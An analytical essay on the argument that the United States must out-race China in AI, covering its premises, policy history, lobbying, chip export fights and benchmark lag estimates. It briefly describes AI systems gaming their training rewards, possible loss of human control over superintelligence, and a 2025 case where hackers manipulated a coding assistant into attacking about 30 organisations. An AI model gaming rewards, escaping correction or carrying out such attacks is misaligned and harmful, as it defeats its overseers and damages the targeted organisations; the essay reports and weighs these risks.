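# The argument that the United States must beat China in AI, and the assumption that AI can be controlled like a weapon

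## The argument in steps, and where it came from

The race argument holds that the United States must develop artificial intelligence (AI) fast, or at least must not slow down, because China would otherwise take the lead. Officials in the Biden and Trump administrations and the heads of several AI companies have made this argument. It has been central to the federal government's AI strategy since July 2025.

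People who make this argument mean different things by "AI". Some mean the chatbots and coding tools now on sale. Others mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. They also explain why some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI. An AI that is good at AI research could help build a successor that is better at it, and the cycle might speed up into an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production.

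Much of the policy dispute is about chips because, for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved AI by adding more data and more compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that trains and runs it. A government can also try to block shipments of chips, which is harder to do with ideas.

### The five premises

Proponents rarely lay the argument out in full. Taken apart, it runs roughly like this:

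1. China is racing for advanced AI.
2. Whoever leads gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. The leader will control what it builds.
4. Caution or regulation costs the lead.
5. The United States cannot rely on any agreement with China.

Therefore the United States should develop AI as fast as it can.

The argument also relies on the value judgement that an American lead would be better than a Chinese one. American proponents usually state this openly, and a reader can accept it and still ask whether the five premises are true.

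Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, similarly tried to split up the argument. The key term there is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014 for superiority great enough to bring complete world domination. Mateusz separates the claim that some AI could give a superpower such an advantage from the claims that it would be good for the United States to get it first, that the country can get it soon enough to make the effort worthwhile, and that racing remains the best option once rivals react. Mateusz complains that advocates argue about the last claim and leave the rest in the background. That seems right, but the list has a gap. It defines the AI as the kind through which the United States might gain dominance, which more or less assumes that the system will work for the United States. Loss of control appears only later,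 as one of the dangers of racing. Premise 3 states the assumption of control separately because that assumption is in doubt.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is about Chinese policy, so it depends on what the Chinese government plans, funds and builds. It also has a weaker form, which is a forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote the fullest case for racing in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he describes what China will do "if and when" its Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". Evidence that China is not racing today does little to refute that forecast.

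Premise 2 raises the question of how useful a lead would be. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A six-month lead might be extremely useful or almost useless, depending on how fast the technology compounds, how easily the follower can copy it, and whether the follower keeps advancing in the meantime.

Premise 3, the control assumption, is that whoever builds an advanced AI will control it as an owner controls a gun. Testing it means examining the comparison with weapons, looking at how well developers control their current systems, and asking whether racing could still be rational if control might fail. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. This is hard because developers train many systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find ways to earn the reward without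 doing what developers want. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI that acts against their intentions. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the technology. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but people who own guns or missiles have no reason to think about the third.

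Premise 4 turns the argument against safety rules, because without it a country could regulate AI and lead at the same time. Premise 5 rules out the remaining alternative, in which both countries slow down together. The record of export rules and arms treaties bears most directly on Premise 5.

The consequences of a false premise depend on which one it is. If China is not racing, or a lead is worth little, then racing is a waste or an unnecessary risk. If caution requires little sacrifice, or an agreement is possible, then there are better options than racing. If premise 2 is true but premise 3 is false, the winner will have built something powerful enough to dominate the world but will not control it, and going faster only makes this happen sooner. The more powerful the system described in premise 2, the worse it would be for premise 3 to be false.

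American conduct can help make Premise 1 true. In an arms race, each state builds up its weapons because the other does. Often the cause is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. After the United States revealed the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union built its own arsenal. A mistaken belief can also start an arms race. Garrison Lovely (2024), in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviets had more nuclear missiles. That claim justified a large military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

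Racing advocates answer that China would race whatever the United States did. Mateusz notes that they make this claim more often than they argue that racing would be worthwhile even if it provoked China. If they are right, American restraint alone would not prevent a race. But if China's choice depends on what the United States does, their argument may help create the race they warn about.

### Two races under one name

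People who say "the AI race" may be talking about either of two contests. One is a race to AGI or superintelligence. The other is a race to spread one country's chips, models and software through the world economy. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, gave the clearest definition of victory in the second, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes: "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." (The stack is everything from the chips up to the applications.)

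The two views of the race lead to opposite policies on chips. If AGI is the finish line, every advanced chip that reaches China shortens the American lead, so it makes sense to block sales. That was broadly the Biden administration's reasoning. If market share is the prize, every chip that an American company doesn't sell helps its Chinese competitors. Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into making its own, and the chipmaker Nvidia called export controls "misguided". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated version of the Trump administration's strategy published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Janet Egan describes the change as a move from restriction toward active promotion of American technology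 abroad.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly. It is hard to see how that could be true of competition for cloud contracts, since a company or country that loses customers one year can try to win them back the next.

Premise 3 matters far more for the race to AGI than for the race to sell chips and office software. The prize in the commercial race comes from adoption, which doesn't require anyone to control a system smarter than they are. Sellers need only ordinary control over their products. A model that misbehaves is a defective product that may do real damage, but customers complain, the developer withdraws or repairs it, and competitors take some of the business.

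In the race to superintelligence, the prize comes from what the system can do. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists, each much smarter than the best human ones, doing decades of military research in a few years, along with superhuman hacking that cripples an enemy's forces. These abilities are useful to the country that builds the system only if the system follows orders. If it doesn't, the country no longer controls them and has no obvious way to regain control.

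The fear of a Chinese victory depends just as much on the assumption that AI can be controlled. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could rule through robotic soldiers and police "programmed to be perfectly obedient", and so never face a coup or a popular revolt. The dictator would first have to solve the control problem. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the Chinese Communist Party can't either, and China building one first would be no more dangerous than anyone else doing so.

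Speakers easily switch between the two races. The Trump administration's strategy calls in a single sentence for both "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and leadership in applying them. Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, could refer to either. But evidence for one race is often weak evidence for the other. In July 2025 Caleb Withers of CNAS judged that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were beating American ones in both capability and usage. That is a good reason to worry about a contest for adoption, but it is little evidence that Beijing wants to build a superintelligence, and even less that anyone could control one.

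### From the 2017 plan to the Action Plan

The American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017. In July of that year China's State Council, its cabinet, published a development plan to bring Chinese AI to "world-leading levels" by 2030 and make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation. According to Transformer, American technology and defence circles took notice immediately. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Lovely, however, reads the plan's target of an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030 as a normal ambition for industrial growth.

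In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, proposed a programme in response to this worry. Its leaders, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former defence official Robert Work, wrote that "we must win the AI competition". Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called China an AI peer in many areas and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories.

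They did not mention AGI in their letter. They feared disinformation, cyberattacks and cheap drones with AI software, and expected "AI tools" to become "weapons of first resort". The control assumption is nearly harmless for such technology, because although a drone can malfunction or fall into the wrong hands, nobody expects it to resist being switched off.

Advocates then began to claim that more was at stake. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in Washington policy circles after that: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Mateusz says this stronger argument became prominent in 2024, mostly because of two essays.

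Aschenbrenner published the first in June. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. He does not take control for granted. He expects "extreme safety risks" and wants the United States to use part of its lead to address them. But he also calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon humanity will ever have developed, which applies the language of 2021 to a new subject.

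Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the second essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October. It proposed an "entente strategy", which he took from a draft by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and share the benefits with countries that supported it (the carrot), until even its adversaries were better off accepting the deal. Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant. The physicist Max Tegmark replied within the month with *The AGI Entente Delusion*, which called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

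Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei holds the strongest form of premise 5, that China would never keep its word. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is tight, because either side could gain too much by breaking it. But once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a deal, with a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. Amodei proposes a similar incentive. Both argue that the United States can't get a reliable agreement with a near-equal and should first become strong enough to set the terms. This is easier to defend than the strongest form of the premise, but it requires China to accept losing the race without trying to prevent it.

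The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) brought the argument to Congress in November 2024. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, modelled on the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations. The supporting evidence was thin. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but Lovely went through the 793 pages and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all of them in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The commission also defined AGI inconsistently, both as AI at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task, which are very different goals for a crash programme.

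The Trump administration published its strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. The administration opened the plan by writing that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. This mostly describes the race for adoption. The administration concluded that private companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", which restates premise 4 as an instruction to government. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wants.

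The same officials had doubts about premise 3, at least for the systems of 2025. In the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), they concede that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood". Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict and it is difficult to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. The officials proposed a research programme on the problem under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

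## How competition with China is invoked in US lobbying and policy

American technology companies had been asking for much the same thing for years when the Trump administration promised in July 2025 to cut red tape in order to beat China. In April 2018, the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg, then the chief executive of Facebook, about privacy after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who work under different rules. Transformer points out that two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government.

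Other executives invoked China to seek government money. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI, both suppliers to the Pentagon, cited the threat from China to argue for a bigger military AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. ChatGPT came out during that period, so the increase can't be attributed to their warnings alone. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him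 that "America Must Win the AI War".

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it merges economic goals with national security and so earns them government patronage. This explanation fits the contractors well, but most of the later requests were for the government to do less.

### Requests for less regulation

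In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to the site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models and didn't account for how risky their uses were.

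On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had placed what *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) calls "basic safety reporting requirements" on companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks took this as proof that Trump was right to revoke the order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 showed that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier, but it didn't show that safety reports had held American companies back.

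Democrats talked about China too. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that within days of R1's release, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told the chamber that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Biden had insisted in his farewell address that month that America, not China, must lead in AI, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also quotes his warning that AI could create new threats "unless safeguards are in place". He evidently thought the country could have safeguards and still lead, which contradicts premise 4, that caution or regulation loses the lead.

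In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the White House's request for comments on its coming Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. It used competition with China to justify requests that have little in common: faster data centre construction, more use of AI in government, looser copyright restrictions on training data, and relief from state AI laws. Someone who badly wants to beat China could support the data centres and still reject the copyright request. More data centres would add compute, but the value of looser copyright rules depends on how much American models would lose without the disputed material, and on whether Chinese developers would go on using it.

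At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". These statements are hard to disagree with because nobody had to say which rules would slow the companies down or by how much.

The most ambitious request of 2025 was a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called it "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down. Advertisements for the moratorium warned against letting China get the upper hand. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. The vote suggests that invoking China does not always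 work, although Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

The campaign then turned to voters. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television ads in 2025 about the AI race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the AI industry and to fight policies that, in its view, would help China reach "global AI superiority".

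### The dispute over chip exports

Companies on both sides of the debate over chip exports say they want to beat China, but they ask the government for opposite policies.

The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on one of these, the H800. After the 2023 rules barred sales of the H800 to China, Nvidia made the H20, which is much slower at training models but still good at running them.

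The Trump administration has changed its policy on these chips several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, which in effect stopped sales. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get addicted to American technology. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. This is a problem for the strategy, because a government that foresees the dependence can act to avoid it.

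On December 2, 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, asked a Senate subcommittee to keep the H200, a far stronger chip, out of China. Chhabra had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Transformer cites a *WIRED* report naming him as one of the people behind the original controls. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that probably around a hundred times as many were being made. He warned that if AI kept advancing at its current rate, relaxing the controls would look like "strategic folly" on the scale of letting China into the World Trade Organization.

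Less than a week later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the government. The Commerce Department turned this into a licensing rule in January 2026. Anthropic kept campaigning, and in May its *2028* (2026) warned that there was only "a limited period of time" to set the terms of the competition. In October the permission still stood, with conditions, and Rendall and colleagues cited it as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia throughout the dispute, resigned in November.

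The two sides disagree about which race matters, the one to AGI or the one for market share, and about how to win the second. Chhabra wants to win the commercial race too, and told the senators that the administration was wise to promote American AI abroad, but he thinks selling chips to China is a bad way to do it. "America should not power China's AI stack," he said, because the chips would help Chinese companies build better models and compete with American ones in other countries.

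Part of the dispute is about facts. Selling a chip to China has at least two effects. It gives Chinese developers more compute now, and it takes a customer away from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, which needs sales to pay for better ones. Sacks and Nvidia give more weight to the lost customer, because Chinese companies that can buy American chips have less reason to put up with Huawei's chips and software. Chhabra answers that Beijing will replace American chips as soon as it can, so sales only give it "breathing room". He said the only addiction the Communist Party will tolerate is other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. He thinks the same thing happened in 5G telecommunications, where foreign suppliers filled the gaps in Chinese technology until Chinese firms were strong enough to push them out.

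The evidence so far doesn't settle whether chip controls have held China back or spurred it to innovate. Supporters of controls can cite David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions. On the other side, the magazine Phenomenal World (2025) judged that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) connects the restrictions with DeepSeek's efficient models and with the appeal of models that users can run on their own machines. Both effects can be real, since a company short of chips has good reason to use them better but might have done better still with more of them. The policy question depends on how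 quickly Huawei would have improved if its customers had been free to buy American chips, which nobody can observe directly.

The government's cut of the proceeds is easier to interpret. It suggests that the administration sees chips as an export like any other and expects ordinary commercial competition, even though it says it is racing for "global dominance". If each shipment brought a rival closer to a decisive strategic advantage, no plausible fee would make up for that.

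Neither side says much about whether the winner would control what it built. Chhabra told the senators that it matters enormously whether AI systems reflect democratic or authoritarian values, which assumes that developers can reliably give a system the values they choose. He did mention misaligned behaviour, but mostly as a risk of Chinese models, whose developers seldom publish tests for it. His best example of the danger involves an American product. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers that it believed were working for the Chinese state and had manipulated its coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It hadn't rebelled, but an adversary of its developer was able to use it for a while.

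### What the speakers' interests prove

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the history of how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four based much of the Transformer article on the paper. The article follows the argument through testimony, advertisements, company submissions and press reports, identifying who used it and what they stood to gain. It finds that the story remained in use after the policies it was supposed to justify had changed, supporting chip controls under Biden and then chip exports under Trump.

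Each policy had its own backers. Transformer links Eric Schmidt, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology to the Biden White House, and notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy funded the last two. It links Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel to Trump. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Open Philanthropy, which now has a new name.

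This history is good evidence of how people use the argument, but weaker evidence of how well it works. Because it is built from examples of companies citing China, it can't show how often they relied on something else, or whether they would have got the same result without citing China. The SB 1047 veto and the failed moratorium suggest that the argument's effect is easy to overrate.

The argument may be true even when the people making it stand to gain from it. Nvidia would make the same case for exports whether or not selling chips to China holds Huawei back, so its support for exports is almost no evidence either way, and we have to look at Huawei to find out. The same is true of Zuckerberg's argument about facial recognition. Transformer itself acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

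Some have argued against their own commercial interest. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China or other restricted regions, and Chhabra said this put national security ahead of "our near-term profit interest". Giving up paying customers is reasonable evidence that the company means what it says. Its support for chip controls is weaker evidence, because Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, so the controls cost Nvidia money and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Chhabra also asked Congress to consider restricting access to frontier models across the whole industry, which would stop American rivals from serving the customers Anthropic had turned away.

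### September 2026

In September 2026 Altman, Elon Musk and Amodei, who now wanted AI development to be deliberately paced, called for the industry to slow down. Eighteen months earlier, Altman's company, OpenAI, had cited China in every one of its policy requests. Now the government cited competition with China to argue against Altman's call for a slowdown.

Trump replied two days after the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). At his golf resort in Ireland on September 13, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, NPR). He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. A country that is ahead could use some of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner had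 proposed, but Trump treated the whole lead as something to keep.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave a similar answer on CNN the same day. If Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, he said, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted the technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, though the heads of several of them had just said they wanted to slow down. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him as also speaking of resisting "some sort of emergency moratorium". The executives had proposed something milder, which *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes as a coordinated slowdown for safety. Trump and his allies dismissed it as overblown or self-serving. Critics of the race argument usually accuse the companies of being self-serving too.

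On September 14, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Calling loss of control a hoax goes well beyond citing China, because it leaves no safety risk to weigh against racing. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had been more careful earlier in the year. He at least acknowledged both risks when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

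Before the executives spoke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told an event on September 8 that if China were to pull away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). But Bessent was also in charge of talks with China. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that by September 16 he was telling Axios that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with Beijing. On September 20, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, he announced that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two countries to have "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), an Associated Press report, noted that Trump was still resisting a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up.

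## Whether China is racing toward the same goal

When Trump, Johnson and Bessent argued against slowing down in September 2026, they assumed premise 1. Much of it can be checked, because the Chinese government publishes its plans, analysts can estimate what Chinese companies spend, and anyone can test most of those companies' models.

### What the Chinese government has planned

China's most comprehensive AI strategy is the AI Plus initiative, a plan for using AI that the State Council published in August 2025. The council wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. According to Transformer, the plan's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with the country's demographic problems, and the text contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. The initiative was modelled on Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to bring online services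 into ordinary industries.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the government will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That goes further than AI Plus, but it is far from a crash programme. Transformer takes the wording to mean that Beijing hasn't committed to any particular approach.

Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology useful in many industries more than a machine that surpasses its makers. China's economic planning agency, in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now", and that AI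 Plus fits this pattern.

Public documents can't rule out a secret project, since no published plan mentioned the Manhattan Project. But a state-led attempt at AGI would have to concentrate a great many chips, and Transformer found no concerted government move to centralise compute. This finding is better evidence than the wording of a plan, although it only describes the situation so far.

The American Action Plan is also mostly about adoption, so judging by government documents alone, it is not clear that Washington is racing to AGI either. In the United States, companies are the main ones trying to build superintelligence, so the fair comparison is with Chinese companies.

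### Chips and money

Chinese AI companies have far less to spend than American ones. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, Caixin Global (2026) reported. These figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China, and Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips over the years. Still, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

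The difference in chip production is even larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' product roadmaps which found that Huawei will produce just 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, which widens the difference. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they can't yet make enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Anthropic has an interest in showing that export controls work, but the research group Epoch AI also found a large difference in spending: in one year, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. (Those two are start-ups, and Alibaba and ByteDance can afford much more.)

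Chinese developers also use foreign chips, some of which they buy legally, so Huawei's 4 percent is not China's share of the world's compute. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the rules don't prevent because they cover chip sales, not remote access. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions, so the present ratio is presumably lower.

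Beijing's behaviour also suggests that it isn't in a great hurry. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, whereas a government that expected the next two or three years to decide everything would take every good chip it could get. China may be racing on a longer timetable, in which its own chip industry matters more than a few extra months of training, but a lead of months would not be decisive in that race.

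### How far behind Chinese models are

In 2026, estimates of how far China was behind the United States in AI ranged from about six weeks to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from using different tests and different definitions of "behind".

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that China would probably match American models that year, but by this measure it didn't. DeepSeek's newest model scored about 145 on the index in December 2025, against about 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

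The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it the best Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included unpublished tests, which developers can't easily train for. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

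To turn such scores into months, CAISI adapted a method from exam design called Item Response Theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then drew a trend line through each country's best models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. The estimated lag still depends on the choice of tasks, but high scores on easy tests don't raise a strong model's estimated ability by much.

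This also helps explain why some reports find near-parity. Caixin Global reported a performance gap of 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. A model can score within a few percent of the leader and still be several months behind, because scores bunch up on tests that the best models have nearly mastered.

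The dispute became much louder on July 16, 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflects the reaction in Washington and Silicon Valley. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, found that how far K3 trailed the US frontier depended heavily on the index. K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index weighted towards AI agents and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on preliminary scores for Epoch's broader index.

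Those figures measure how long ago American models reached K3's current level. The race argument depends on how long China would need to reach the current American level, which is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast. scaling01 expected Moonshot or its competitor Z.ai to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about eight or nine months after that model's release, with a plausible range of roughly six and a half to twelve and a half months. The forecast gap is longer than the past one because Anthropic's models have been improving faster than the Chinese ones.

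K3 lagged furthest behind American models in cyber capabilities, the field that most worries governments. British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. By mid-September, K3 had also dropped from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking because American companies had released stronger models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November, Ahmed estimated that the gap could be up to nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

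On the broader tests, the best Chinese models have been roughly four to nine months behind in 2026. The gap may well have narrowed since early 2025. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open models were six to ten months behind at that time and four to seven months behind more recently. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, and scaling01 suspects that the unreleased American models were further ahead than the public could see.

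### How followers stay close

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, partly explains how Chinese companies with so little compute are only months behind. A company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This spares it much of the work of finding out what good training data looks like. In a milder version, the company uses the stronger model to grade its own model's answers.

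American AI companies forbid distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and Anthropic says Chinese developers get around the ban with thousands of fraudulent accounts. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit them with using their compute more efficiently. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to their progress. scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on one index since about the autumn of 2025. Heavy distillation would explain that, but so would the fact that it is easier to reproduce an advance than to make it first.

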